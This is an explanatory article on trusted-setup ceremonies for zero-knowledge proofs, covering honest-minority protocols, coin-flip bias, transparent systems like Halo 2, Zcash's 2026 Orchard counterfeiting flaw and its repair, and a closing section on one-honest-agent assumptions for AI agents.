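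Some of the savings that Guang and colleagues found come from six symmetries of secp256k1. BN254 and BLS12-381 have these symmetries too, because their equations have the same form, y^2 = x^3 plus a constant. Savings that depend on the special form of secp256k1's prime would not apply to them.

Slow quantum computers also threaten setups. IonQ, which builds quantum computers, calculates that 20,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit key in under 26 days. This is a claim about its own kind of technology, but Long and colleagues cite a similar estimate for neutral-atom machines, which would need about 26,000 qubits and take days. They also cite a forecast that a full attack on a 256-bit curve will become possible between 2027 and 2033.

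### If ordinary computers are enough

An attacker might not have to wait for a quantum computer. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed on 3 December 2026 that a new and valid discovery affects algorithms in current use. Its chief technology officer declined to say which algorithms, or whether the threat involves quantum computers. Three days later, the Ethereum Foundation issued a warning about Tornado Cash that concerned today's computers. If today's computers can calculate discrete logarithms on the curve behind a reference string, anyone with enough of them can carry out an on-setup attack.

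A ceremony's security depends on a mathematical problem staying hard to solve for as long as people use its output. Participants can erase their secrets, but they can't withdraw the published string, and an attacker can save it until someone finds a better way to solve the problem. Running another ceremony on the same elliptic curve would give only brief protection, because the attacker could repeat the calculation on the new string.

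## Why can ceremonies rely on one honest party when other protocols need a majority?

A protocol for holding a secret ballot or agreeing on a plan usually fails if half of the participants cheat, and sometimes if only a third do. A ceremony is still safe if all but one of its participants cheat. The main reason is that nobody needs to recover tau afterwards, so it does no harm if one participant makes recovery impossible by refusing to help. Most other protocols have to keep working when somebody refuses, so they let a large enough group act without the rest.

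### Agreeing on an order

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), imagine generals who surround a city and have to agree, by messenger, whether to attack or retreat together. Some of them are traitors. Suppose a commander gives orders to two lieutenants. The first receives an order to attack, but the second tells her he was told to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent different orders, and she can't tell which. She has to attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor and the second lieutenant was in fact told to retreat, he will retreat for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants will do opposite things. Lamport and colleagues extend this to larger armies and show that a solution exists only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

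Signatures remove this limit. A lying lieutenant can't forge the commander's signature on an order to retreat, and a commander who signs both orders reveals that he is a traitor. The loyal lieutenants can then all follow the same order, however many traitors there are.

Signatures help less if every general starts with an opinion and they must agree on one. If half of them sign "attack" and half sign "retreat", everyone knows who signed what, but not which half is loyal. According to Yanai (2019), with f traitors, getting one general's message to everyone takes only f + 1 participants, while agreement takes 2f + 1. Yanai also warns of a circular argument. People can check signatures only if they already agree on each other's public keys, and distributing those keys without signatures again takes an honest share of more than two-thirds.

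Participants in a ceremony don't need to agree on a value for tau, and they can use pairing checks and proofs of knowledge, rather than a vote, to decide whether a contribution is valid. However, they all need to see the same public record. Ben-Sasson and colleagues assume such a record in their 2015 protocol and suggest that Bitcoin's blockchain could provide it, but Bitcoin is safe only if honest miners have most of the computing power. A ceremony may therefore still depend on an honest majority for its record, though not for the secrecy of tau.

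### Why recovering a secret takes a majority

In the 1980s cryptographers worked out what people who distrust one another can calculate together without revealing their private inputs, such as votes. Many of their protocols rely on secret sharing. Suppose Alice wants any two of three people to be able to recover a secret number, 7. She picks a random line that equals 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 5x, and gives each person one of its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. Any two of these points determine the line, and therefore the secret. One point alone doesn't reveal the secret, because lines through it can have any value at x = 0.

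If recovering the secret takes k of n shares, k − 1 colluders learn nothing about it, and it can still be recovered when n − k people lose or withhold their shares. The numbers of tolerated colluders and absentees add up to n − 1, so more protection against collusion means less protection against absence. Here are some of the choices for six people.

| Shares needed | Colluders who learn nothing | Absences that do no harm |
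|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 |

If f cheating parties might either collude or disappear, both k − 1 and n − k must be at least f, so n must be at least 2f + 1, which means an honest majority. A six-person ceremony is like the last row, because working out tau takes all six secrets. A single absence would destroy the result of a ballot with that requirement, but it does no harm in a ceremony because nobody needs to recover tau.

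Cheaters can also lie about their shares. If the third person claims 30 instead of 22, each pair of points gives a different secret (7, 3 or 92 modulo 101), and nobody can tell who lied. A fourth share, 27, lets the others identify the false one, because 12, 17 and 27 fall on a line and no other three of the claimed values do. Correcting one lie takes four people, and correcting f lies takes 3f + 1.

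Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988), in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation*, used this kind of error correction in a protocol for any calculation. If fewer than a third of the participants cheat and each pair has a private channel, the protocol never gives a wrong result and withstands attackers with unlimited computing power. Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård, in *Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols*, independently reached almost the same result, but with a tiny chance of error.

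Even if nobody lies, the protocol by Ben-Or and colleagues protects the inputs only if fewer than half of the participants pool what they see. To multiply two shared numbers, each participant multiplies their own two shares. If each number's shares are points on a line, the multiplied shares lie on a parabola, so recovering the product takes three points instead of two. Hiding the numbers from f colluders requires polynomials of degree f, and recovering the product then takes 2f + 1 points, each from a different participant.

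Rabin and Ben-Or, in *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* (1989), raised the limit on cheats who lie from a third of the participants to a half. They added a broadcast channel and a way to catch altered shares. Along with the share 22, the third person receives a tag, say 10. The person checking the share receives 4 and 62, because 22 + 4 × 10 = 62. To pass off 30 as the share, the third person would need the tag 8, since 30 + 4 × 8 is also 62. They can't work this out without knowing the 4, so they have one chance in 100 of guessing right, and a much smaller chance with larger numbers.

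*How to Play any Mental Game* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987) had already reached the limit of one half by assuming the existence of trapdoor functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. Each participant first splits their input into pieces and distributes them so that any majority can recover it. Participants then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each message to show that they followed the rules. If a cheat stops sending messages, the others rebuild the cheat's input and carry on. A dishonest majority could use the same pieces to read everyone's input.

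A protocol that doesn't try to replace quitters doesn't need an honest majority. Goldreich and two colleagues showed that when everyone follows the rules, even if all but one of the participants pool what they see, they learn no more about the last person's input than the result reveals. Zero-knowledge proofs force anyone who stays in the protocol to follow the rules. Their paper *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem* explains that a dishonest majority can then only stop the calculation, and the others can see who did it. A ceremony works on the same principle, but uses proofs of knowledge and pairing checks instead of general zero-knowledge proofs.

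Protecting a lone honest participant in this way depends on some mathematical problem being hard to solve. Ben-Or and colleagues point out that without such a problem, two people can't find out whether at least one of them holds a 1 unless somebody's bit leaks. Protocols with enough honest participants can avoid this assumption. But using such a protocol to make tau wouldn't protect a ceremony from advances in mathematics, because the published string determines tau however it was made.

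| Protocol | Cheats tolerated | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamport and colleagues, unsigned messages | Fewer than 1/3 | Loyal generals follow the same order | Messages arrive, and their senders are known |
| Lamport and colleagues, signed messages | Any number | Loyal generals follow the same order | Nobody can forge a signature |
| Ben-Or and colleagues | Fewer than 1/3 | Private inputs and a correct result | Private channels |
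| Chaum and colleagues | Fewer than 1/3 | The same, with a tiny chance of error | Private channels |
| Rabin and Ben-Or | Fewer than 1/2 | The same, with a tiny chance of error | Private channels and a broadcast channel |
| Goldreich and colleagues, honest majority | Fewer than 1/2 | Private inputs and a correct result | Trapdoor functions |
| Goldreich and colleagues, no honest majority | Any number | Private inputs, but cheats can prevent a result | Trapdoor functions |
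| Ben-Sasson and colleagues (2015 ceremony protocol) | All but one | A safe string, if the protocol finishes | Broadcast channel, hard mathematical problems |
| Kohlweiss and colleagues (two-phase ceremony) | All but one in each phase | Nobody can forge proofs | Problems related to discrete logarithms are hard |

### The coin that one side sees first

A participant who quits can do more than delay a result. Suppose Alice and Bob want to toss a coin over the internet. Each picks a bit and publishes a commitment to it, such as a hash of the bit together with a long random number. Then Alice reveals her bit and Bob reveals his. The result is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ.

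Bob knows the result as soon as Alice reveals her bit. If he wants a 1 and the result is 0, he can claim that his connection failed. Alice might then toss her own coin. Bob gets a 1 half the time without quitting, and Alice's coin gives him one in half of the remaining cases, so he gets a 1 in 75% of cases. Alice could instead count any disconnection as a 0. This works if they are betting and she knows that Bob wants a 1, but if Bob secretly wanted a 0, he could then get it every time.

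Adding rounds helps only slowly. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considers the fallback bit each person would output if the other vanished at a given moment. Before the first message, the two fallback bits are independent, so they agree half the time if they are fair. By the end, they should always agree. With r rounds of two messages each, agreement has to rise from 50% to 100% over 2r messages, so some message must raise it by at least 1/(4r).

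The sender of that message can check their own fallback bit first. If it is the bit they want, they send the message and then quit. Otherwise they quit without sending it. For at least one choice of target, 0 or 1, this strategy shifts the other person's result by at least half of the increase in agreement.

If the two participants always agree when both are honest, Cleve's exact bound on the bias is 1/(8r + 2), so getting the bias below one in a million would take at least 125,000 rounds. Cleve also describes a protocol that takes the majority of r coins, so that quitting matters only when the count is nearly tied. Its bias is about 1/√r, so reaching the same target would take roughly a trillion rounds. *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* reports that for more than two decades, the bias of the best known protocols shrank no faster than this as rounds were added.

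Cleve extends the result to larger groups by treating each half as one person. If half the participants are dishonest, they can always bias the coin.

### Why quitting doesn't break a ceremony

Like Bob with the coin, Carol can compute the string that her contribution to a ceremony would produce and disconnect if she doesn't like it. This would have stopped the 2016 ceremony, but in later ones the coordinator moves on to the next person, who builds on Alice's and Bob's contributions.

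A ceremony's requirements for secrecy therefore differ from its requirements for completion. The 2016 ceremony needed one honest participant out of six to keep tau secret, but it couldn't finish without all six. Later ceremonies also need one honest contributor for secrecy, but to finish they mainly need a coordinator that keeps working.

Carol still has some influence, because she can withdraw or keep trying secrets until she likes the result. This kind of influence would make a coin toss unfair, because a second try raises Bob's chances from 50% to 75%. But a ceremony only has to avoid a tiny set of bad outcomes. Suppose an attacker could forge proofs for one in 2^100 of the possible values of tau. If Bob's secret is random and unknown to Carol, each secret she tries leads to a tau that is equally likely to be any non-zero value. After 2^40 tries, the chance that she has found one of the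 values that allow forgery is at most 2^40 / 2^100, which is less than one in 10^18.

The string would be a poor source of lottery numbers, though. If its last digit determined the winner, Carol would need only about ten tries to find a secret that made her win.

### Other systems that need one honest party

Chains of mix servers, which David Chaum proposed in 1981, hide who sent which message. Each server collects a batch of encrypted messages, removes one layer of encryption from each, and passes them on in random order. If Alice, Bob and Carol each run a server and only Bob keeps his shuffle secret, Alice and Carol still can't match the outgoing messages to their senders, because Bob's shuffle could have put the messages in any order, just as his secret number could have led to any tau. But any of the three can stop the messages by switching off their own server.

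In 2012 David Wolinsky, Henry Corrigan-Gibbs, Bryan Ford and Aaron Johnson described "anytrust" systems, in which many users rely on a small group of servers and assume that at least one is honest, without knowing which. In their anonymity network, Dissent, each user shares a secret random mask with every server and adds all the masks to what they send. One honest server is enough to hide who sent a message. However, every server must help remove the masks before anyone can read the messages, so the whole round is unreadable if any server is missing.

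SPDZ, a protocol from the same year for general calculations, splits each private number into shares that add up to it, so the number can be recovered only if all the participants combine their shares. If anyone alters a share, secret tags expose the cheating, much as in Rabin and Ben-Or's protocol, and the honest participants stop.

These systems need every server or participant to stay until the work is done. This is reasonable for a few well-run servers, but it wouldn't suit a ceremony in which thousands of volunteers each take one turn and leave.

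### Systems that need a threshold

Some services must keep running when a member goes offline. Feldman describes verifiable secret sharing, which requires a quorum to recover a secret, and notes that flipping a fair coin reduces to it. Suppose Alice and Bob toss their coin with eight other people, and any six of the ten can recover a shared bit. Everyone shares a random bit with the group before the group opens all the bits and combines them. Bob can no longer spoil the toss by withholding his bit, because the others can open it without him. But six dishonest members could open the honest members' bits early and then choose their own bits to get the result they want.

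Threshold signatures work in a similar way. Any k of n members can together sign a message with a key that none of them holds alone. The randomness service drand, which several organisations run jointly, uses these signatures to produce public random numbers at regular intervals. Each message has only one valid signature, so the signers can't choose between several results, though k colluding members could calculate future numbers in advance. Kohlweiss and colleagues mention threshold signatures as a possible source for a ceremony's closing beacon, but note that these signatures need their own complex setup ceremony.

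Members of a threshold group also have to guard their shares for as long as the service uses them, because an attacker might steal one share this year and another next year. A ceremony contributor only has to guard their secret until they erase it.

### Keeping a secret once, or watching every week

In his essay collection *Proof of Stake*, Buterin classifies systems by how many participants they have (N) and how many of those have to behave as expected. Blockchains need about half of N. Trusted setups and systems based on fraud proofs both need only one, though the honest participant has a very different job in each. Buterin considers "1 of N" much closer to needing nobody than to needing half.

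In a rollup that uses fraud proofs, an operator publishes the new balances, and the system accepts them unless someone proves within a set period, often about a week, that they are wrong. One honest watcher is enough to stop a wrong update, but for every update, an honest watcher has to be online, have the data, notice any error and get the proof onto the blockchain in time. That last step depends on the blockchain's honest majority.

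Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance each week that nobody is watching properly. Over ten years, the chance of at least one unwatched week is about 41%. If a ceremony had a one in a thousand chance that every contributor failed, that chance would still be one in a thousand ten years later, as long as the mathematics remained sound.

Watching has advantages too. New watchers can join at any time, whereas nobody can add an honest contributor to a string already in use without replacing it. Buterin writes that users of a 1-of-N system can switch to someone else if the person they rely on disappears or "turns evil". This is true of watchers, but if every contributor to a ceremony kept their secret, users would have nobody to switch to and probably wouldn't know they needed to. An operator who cheats in an unwatched week also leaves false balances that anyone can find by repeating the calculation,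 while a leaked tau casts doubt on every proof that relies on the string.

*Do Trust Models Deserve Their Title*, the full text of Buterin's essay on HackerNoon, also considers motives. Looking for fraud is slightly altruistic by default, because it takes computing work that may never earn anything. If watchers are so reliable that nobody tries to cheat, they find nothing and may stop looking, which makes cheating attractive again. Buterin says that designers can change the rules so that watchers are rewarded. A ceremony contributor needs to stay motivated only until the secret is destroyed, because no later bribe can recover it.

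Watchers are also easier to test than ceremony contributors. An operator can publish a false balance on a test network and see whether anyone objects. Ceremony organisers have no similar test for whether a contributor kept a copy of their secret.

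## Can trusted setups be done away with?

Trusted setups can be done away with if users accept larger proofs. A transparent proof system generates its public parameters without any secret, so nobody has anything to leak or delete. Zcash adopted one, Halo 2, in May 2022 for a new shielded pool called Orchard. Four years later, a researcher found that Orchard had allowed counterfeiting since its first day because of a mistake unrelated to its parameters.

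### Generators that nobody chose

Halo 2 uses group elements called generators in place of powers of tau. They come from hashing public text, so anyone can recompute them. In the toy group, raising a number to the sixth power modulo 607 always gives a member of the cycle of 101 elements. If hashing the words "generator 1" gives 3, the first generator is 3^6 modulo 607, which is 122. If the next three hashes give 5, 7 and 11, the other generators are 450, 498 and 335.

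The polynomial X^2 + 3 from the earlier examples has the coefficients 3, 0, 1 and 0, including a zero for the missing X^3 term. To commit to it, the prover raises each generator to the matching coefficient and multiplies the results. The commitment here is 122^3 × 498 = 93.

The generators have a hidden relation, because 498 happens to be 122^26. Anyone who knew this could pass off 93 as a commitment to the constant 29, since 122^29 is also 93, and then "prove" that f(2) is 29 instead of 7. In a group large enough for real use, finding this exponent would mean solving the discrete logarithm problem. Unlike in a trusted setup, nobody needed to know the exponent to make the parameters.

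### Halving the claim

The prover now has to show that f(2) = 7 without sending every coefficient. This means showing that multiplying each coefficient in (3, 0, 1, 0) by the matching power of two in (1, 2, 4, 8) and adding the results gives 7. An inner-product argument halves both lists in each round.

1. The prover multiplies the second half of the coefficients by the first half of the powers, which gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1, and the first half of the coefficients by the second half of the powers, which gives 3 × 4 + 0 × 8 = 12. The prover commits to both results.
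2. The verifier picks a random challenge, say 2. (In practice a hash supplies it, as in Schnorr's method.)
3. The prover adds 2 times the second half of the coefficients to the first half and gets (5, 0). Both sides add the second half of the powers, divided by 2, to the first half and get (3, 6).
4. The new claim is that these shorter lists give 7 + 2 × 1 + 12/2 = 15. They do, because 5 × 3 + 0 × 6 = 15.

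In the second round the cross terms are 0 and 30. With a challenge of 3, the first list shrinks to the single number 5 and the second to 3 + 6/3 = 5. The claim becomes 15 + 3 × 0 + 30/3 = 25. The prover reveals the last coefficient, 5, and the verifier checks that 5 × 5 is 25.

A cheat who claims that f(2) = 50 has to fix the cross terms before seeing the challenge. The false claim turns into a true one only if the challenge solves a particular quadratic equation, so at most two of the 100 possible challenges would help. In the much larger groups used in practice, the chance of drawing such a challenge is negligible.

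Each round adds two group elements to the proof. A polynomial with a million coefficients takes 20 rounds and therefore 40 elements, or 1,280 bytes at 32 bytes each. (Real proofs also mix in random numbers, so that the last coefficient reveals nothing private.)

### Postponing the expensive check

The verifier also has to make sure that the final 5 belongs to the commitment 93, which means shrinking the list of generators in the same way. Shrinking the powers was quick, because the result is (1 + 2/3) × (1 + 4/2), with one factor for each round. The generators have no such shortcut. Their result is

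122 × 450^(1/3) × 498^(1/2) × 335^(1/6),

where dividing modulo 101 turns the fractions into whole numbers. Every generator appears in it. With a million coefficients, the verifier needs 20 factors for the powers but about a million exponentiations for the generators, whereas a KZG verifier needs only a couple of pairings.

Halo 2 can postpone this work with a technique called accumulation. The verifier provisionally accepts the prover's value for the combined generator and saves the claim to check later. Many saved claims can be merged into one with random weights, so a thousand proofs need only one pass through the generators. If any claim is false, the merged claim is almost certainly false too.

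A proof can even contain the quick part of checking an earlier proof and pass along the claim saved for later, so that one slow check at the end covers a chain of proofs. Halo 2 uses a pair of elliptic curves, Pallas and Vesta, that suit this purpose. As oxarbitrage explains in *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack*, the number of points on each curve equals the prime that the other curve uses for its coordinates, so a circuit on one curve can efficiently verify a proof on the other. Orchard doesn't chain proofs like this, but Zcash's computers merge the slow checks for many payments.

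### What transparency costs

STARKs, another family of transparent systems, avoid elliptic curves. The prover evaluates a polynomial at many more points than are needed to determine it, hashes all the values into a tree, and publishes the hash at the top. The verifier asks for the values at random positions and tests whether they fit a polynomial of the right degree. Each value comes with the hashes that link it to the top. For 30 positions with 20 hashes each, at 32 bytes per hash, the hashes alone take 19,200 bytes.

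*A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs* (2025) measured 384 bytes for a Groth16 proof and 68,564 bytes for a STARK. The Groth16 figure is twice the size given earlier, presumably because the software stored the three group elements uncompressed. A million proofs would take up 384 megabytes with Groth16 and about 69 gigabytes with STARKs.

Halo 2 proofs are in between in size. The Halo 2 proof for an Orchard payment with two inputs and two outputs takes 7,264 bytes, according to the formula in Zcash's protocol specification. The same payment in the older Sapling pool needs four Groth16 proofs, which total 768 bytes.

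| | Ceremony? | Typical proof | Checking time | Mathematical basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | Yes | 192 bytes | Nearly the same for every circuit | Pairings and discrete logarithms |
| Halo 2 | No | Several kilobytes | Grows with the circuit, but proofs can share the work | Discrete logarithms |
| STARKs | No | Tens of kilobytes | Grows slowly with the circuit | Hash functions |

The main reason to choose Groth16 is that its proofs are tiny. Its advantage in speed is less clear. *zk-DEAP* (2026), which tested proofs for a system that adds up encrypted data, found that checking a SNARK took 9.7 milliseconds and checking a STARK took 1.1. Generation times were similar, at 80 and 73 milliseconds. *A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs* also found SNARKs slower to verify on most devices. Pairings take a fixed amount of time, which for small statements like these is longer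 than the STARK's many hashes take.

### Orchard and the older pools

Electric Coin Company developed Halo 2 so that Zcash's users would no longer depend on ceremonies and its developers could change a circuit without organising another ceremony. The company also hoped that chains of proofs would eventually let Zcash handle many more payments.

Orchard became the main pool, holding nearly 88% of all shielded coins at its height, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026). But the pools that depend on ceremony parameters still hold coins. In April 2026, a developer wrote in the forum thread *Sapling withdraw-only discussion kickoff* that Sapling had about 600,000 ZEC, down from 1.1 million at the start of 2024. It still accounted for 18% of shielded activity, almost all of it payouts to miners. The developer suggested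 closing Sapling to deposits around June 2027, mainly because its coins would be unrecoverable if quantum computers broke the cryptography. The original pool, Sprout, already refuses deposits, and ZEC holders are expected to vote on when to shut it completely.

### The missing constraint

A coin in a shielded pool is a record called a note. To spend a note, its owner publishes a serial number, the nullifier, and the network rejects any nullifier it has seen before. The nullifier depends on the owner's secret keys, so the circuit must check that the prover used the right keys. Otherwise the owner could produce several nullifiers for the same note and spend it several times.

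Orchard's circuit was supposed to check the keys against the address that received the note. In the toy group, suppose Alice's address consists of the numbers 7 and 247, and her keys combine into 9. The check should pass because 7^9 = 247. If she made up keys that combine into 5, the check should fail because 7^5 = 418.

But the circuit didn't force the calculation to start from 7. Alice could start from 155 instead, because 155^5 is also 247. She can easily find 155 by taking the fifth root of 247 within the group. She could do the same with any made-up keys and get a fresh nullifier every time. On an elliptic curve, the equivalent of raising to a power is scalar multiplication. Orchard's version had three stages, and only the middle one left the starting point unconstrained, but an attacker could solve for a suitable value there too.

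The mistake was in two lines of code. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026) explains that the programmers had used assign_advice, which fills in a private number, instead of copy_advice, which also adds an equation tying that number to an earlier one. A separate equation kept the starting point the same throughout the loop, so the repair only had to constrain it at the first step.

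The advisory describes a second attack. An attacker who had learned the contents of someone else's note, for instance by breaking into the owner's wallet software, could have spent it with their own signing key, even if the owner kept the real key on a separate hardware device.

### Five days

Shielded Labs, one of the organisations that develop Zcash, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby in April 2026 to look for flaws before attackers did. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and Hornby found the flaw the next day while using the model for a targeted review of the Orchard circuit. In *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) report that he and the model then wrote a complete exploit, which produced unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network.

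BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) notes that years of human auditing and reviews of the same circuit with older models had missed the flaw. BlockSec, which sells audits, credits the discovery to the combination of an expert who knew where to look and a model that could check the constraints one by one.

Hornby told engineers at Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL) just before midnight on 29 May. They organised an emergency fork, a change to the network's rules, that blocked all Orchard transactions. A second fork reopened the pool with a corrected circuit.

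Sources date these steps differently, mostly because of time zones. The first fork took effect at about 21:30 US Mountain Time on 1 June (03:30 UTC on 2 June), and the second at 04:05 UTC on 3 June (still 2 June in Mountain Time). Wilcox and colleagues therefore date the fix to 1 June and the end of the response to 2 June, while BlockSec gives 2 and 3 June. The one real discrepancy, noted by Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Pricing the Unprovable*, is that official posts put the first fork at 02:00 to 02:30 UTC, at least an hour before the block's timestamp.

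### Did anyone counterfeit coins?

The flaw existed from Orchard's launch on 31 May 2022, and nobody can tell from the blockchain whether anyone used it, because a nullifier made with false keys looks like any other. By contrast, when someone created 184 billion bitcoins through a bug in 2010, everyone could see them immediately, as The Block reports in *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026).

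Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw earlier. They argue that many of the world's best cryptographers had missed it, that Hornby had unusual skill and the newest tools, and that the developers closed it within days. The first argument is the strongest, because the other two mostly concern the race after the new model came out. But it only concerns who was capable of finding the flaw, and Gabizon's discovery in 2018 shows that one person can find what everyone else has missed. Wilcox and colleagues themselves say that users shouldn't have to rely on their assessment.

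Investors seem to have cared about this uncertainty. Cha and colleagues compared Zcash's price with a prediction based on Bitcoin's movements. In the 24 hours after the repair was announced, the difference was only about 1%. After the statement on 4 June that nobody could rule out past counterfeiting, Zcash lost 16% relative to the prediction. But it had already lost 13% in the 24 hours before the statement, so the statement may not have caused the later fall.

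### The turnstile

A rule called the turnstile prevents more value from leaving a shielded pool than publicly entered it. The rule relies on the pool's public balance, which also gave the most direct evidence about the 2018 flaw. A counterfeiter could have created any number of coins inside Orchard but could not have withdrawn more than the pool's recorded balance. This is why Wilcox and colleagues can call the possible counterfeiting unlimited even though the total supply is described as protected in the GitHub Advisory Database.

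The turnstile protects the currency as a whole, but not every holder. Suppose Orchard contains 100 genuine coins and a counterfeiter adds 10. If the counterfeiter withdraws 10 coins first, the honest holders still have 100 coins in the pool, but it will release only 90. Holders who leave early recover all their coins, so the loss falls on the shrinking group who remain.

| Genuine coins already withdrawn | Genuine coins left | Coins the pool will still release | Share covered |
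|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 80 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Cha and colleagues model this as a bank run. Even holders who doubt that any counterfeits exist have a reason to leave early, and each departure strengthens that reason for those who remain. But selling many coins at once lowers the price, which discourages some holders from leaving.

### Ironwood

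On 28 July 2026, Zcash opened a new pool called Ironwood and closed Orchard to deposits. Ironwood uses the corrected Orchard circuit and Halo 2, so it needed no ceremony either. It keeps separate lists of notes and nullifiers, and coins can move from Orchard to Ironwood only through the turnstile, which makes the amount of each transfer public.

Zcash's turnstile limits the coins leaving the Orchard pool to its recorded balance, so counterfeiting in that pool can't inflate the total supply. But the turnstile doesn't distinguish genuine coins from counterfeits. If counterfeits exist and their owner moves them first, genuine coins will be stranded. ZODL's *What is the turnstile in Zcash?* is therefore misleading in saying that genuine coins will migrate and any counterfeits will be left behind. A reader of the original disclosure raised this objection in the same forum thread.

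Orchard held about 3.66 million ZEC, worth roughly $1.7 billion, when Ironwood opened. Galaxy Research, part of a company that invests in cryptocurrencies, reports that about 3.29 million remained there on 30 July, while Ironwood had received at least 410,000. These figures don't show whether anyone had used the flaw, because with 3.29 million coins left to release, the turnstile would have let someone withdraw even a very large amount of counterfeit ZEC without any sign of trouble.

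If Orchard empties without the turnstile flagging an excess, this would not prove that nobody ever used the flaw, although Galaxy Research writes that it would. As with the 2018 flaw, coins whose owners have lost their keys could cover a counterfeiter's withdrawals. The turnstile also can't detect the second attack, in which a thief spends somebody else's genuine note. Moving to a new pool early reduces privacy, because the first arrivals have fewer others to hide among.

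### What the Lean proof covers

Ironwood's developers also wanted to rule out another flaw of the same kind, so they wrote a mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Block reports that such work once took years, but AI assistance cut it to weeks.

According to ZODL's *What is the Ironwood shielded pool?*, the proof rules out design errors that would allow undetectable counterfeiting. The proof depends on cryptographic assumptions and doesn't cover every line of the code. An attacker who could calculate discrete logarithms on Zcash's curves could forge proofs, even though the theorems would still be correct.

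CoinMarketCap's *ZEC Jumps 12% as Zcash Nears Proof Against Counterfeit Bugs* reports that the developers concentrate on the design because only a mistake in the rules can go undetected forever. If a bug in a node's software makes it accept an invalid proof, the proof stays on the blockchain, and anyone can expose it later by replaying the history with correct software. But the circuit is part of the rules, and programmers write it in ordinary code. Orchard's written specification required the right check, and the code that built the circuit left it out. A proof about the design therefore helps only as far as the design in Lean matches the circuit that the network uses.

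An earlier effort shows how a formal model can differ from the real code. In June, zkSecurity spent a week auditing the corrected code and proved in Lean that the whole Orchard circuit was sound. Its auditors had translated the circuit by hand with AI help, and warned that they might have accidentally verified a different circuit. For example, one of the hash components gives a prover too much freedom if the message is empty. The AI's translation required messages to contain at least one piece, which made the theorem provable and hid the bug. This did no harm because Orchard never hashes an empty message. zkSecurity still thought its process would very probably have exposed any flaw in the circuit as a whole, and began work on a version that a computer could match to the real code.

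A theorem can also be true without ruling out the relevant flaw. The Lean project that oxarbitrage describes includes a proof that multiplying step by step on the curve gives the correct result. The theorem also holds for the flawed circuit, whose only error was to leave the starting point unconstrained.

### The case for keeping ceremonies

Leaving out the setup removed one way to counterfeit coins, but a ceremony with about 90 contributors had already made that kind of attack unlikely to succeed. Zcash has had two known flaws that allowed counterfeiting, one that Gabizon found in 2018 and one in Orchard, and neither required a dishonest participant. Neither affected users who had kept their coins in Sapling, which relies on a ceremony. Halo 2 is also vulnerable to quantum computers, as Sapling is. An attacker would have to calculate the relation between two generators only once to keep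 forging proofs, much as with tau. The format of Ironwood's notes should let owners recover them after such an attack, but Ironwood's proofs would no longer be sound.

Circuit errors threaten every kind of proof system, and automated tools don't yet catch most of them. *SoK: ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) tested six tools on real bugs in circuits written in Circom, a popular circuit language. At least one tool found the bug in 46% of cases when the researchers isolated the faulty part, but in only 20% when they supplied the whole project. Most projects would probably prevent more counterfeiting by checking their circuits more thoroughly than by replacing a well-run ceremony.

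A flawed circuit is easier to replace in a transparent system. Zcash's developers replaced Orchard's circuit five days after Hornby found the flaw. With Groth16, the corrected circuit would have needed a new phase two. Sapling's took about three months, and a rushed one would have had fewer participants and left outsiders less time to check the software. A universal reference string also avoids the need for a new phase two.

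Ceremonies make the most sense where many computers have to store or check each proof, or where a smart contract charges for every byte. New projects still choose them for this reason. zkSecurity's news page lists a payment pool from Upflam that uses Groth16 with a ceremony open to the public. Some systems make a large STARK and then a small Groth16 proof that the STARK is valid, so the blockchain has to check only the Groth16 proof. Anyone who relies on that proof is trusting a ceremony, even though the STARK needed none.

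## When is one honest participant enough among AI agents?

One honest AI agent is enough for the same tasks as one honest person, such as making a secret that nobody knows or a random number that nobody could have chosen. It isn't enough when a group has to decide what is true, because the other members can outvote it. Ten agents may give much less protection than ten people, since the agents may all use the same model or run on one company's computers.

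An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a command line. Agents could contribute to a real ceremony or use the same pattern for other joint tasks, such as drawing a shared random number or splitting a key. Researchers have written very little about either, and nobody seems to have run a ceremony with AI agents as contributors. The nearest design is *Layer 2 Coordinated Trusted Setup for Continuous CRS Generation* (2026), in which the servers that order a rollup's transactions hold one ceremony round after another. These servers are ordinary programs, and the design keeps the usual assumption that at least one of them is honest in each round. For joint tasks, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) suggests commitments and verifiable secret sharing, but says it is unclear how to apply them to agents that communicate in free text. The conditions below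 are therefore inferred from why ceremonies work, and nobody seems to have tested them on agents.

### Four conditions

1. **One honest act settles the matter for good.** Once Bob has put his 7 into the string and erased it, no later bribe or break-in can undo the protection.
2. **Others can check that the act was included.** The transcript shows whether the final string builds on Bob's.
3. **Quitting does no harm.** If Carol leaves, the next person carries on from Bob's string.
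4. **The participants don't all fail for the same reason.** A single bad disc image could have exposed all six secrets in 2016.

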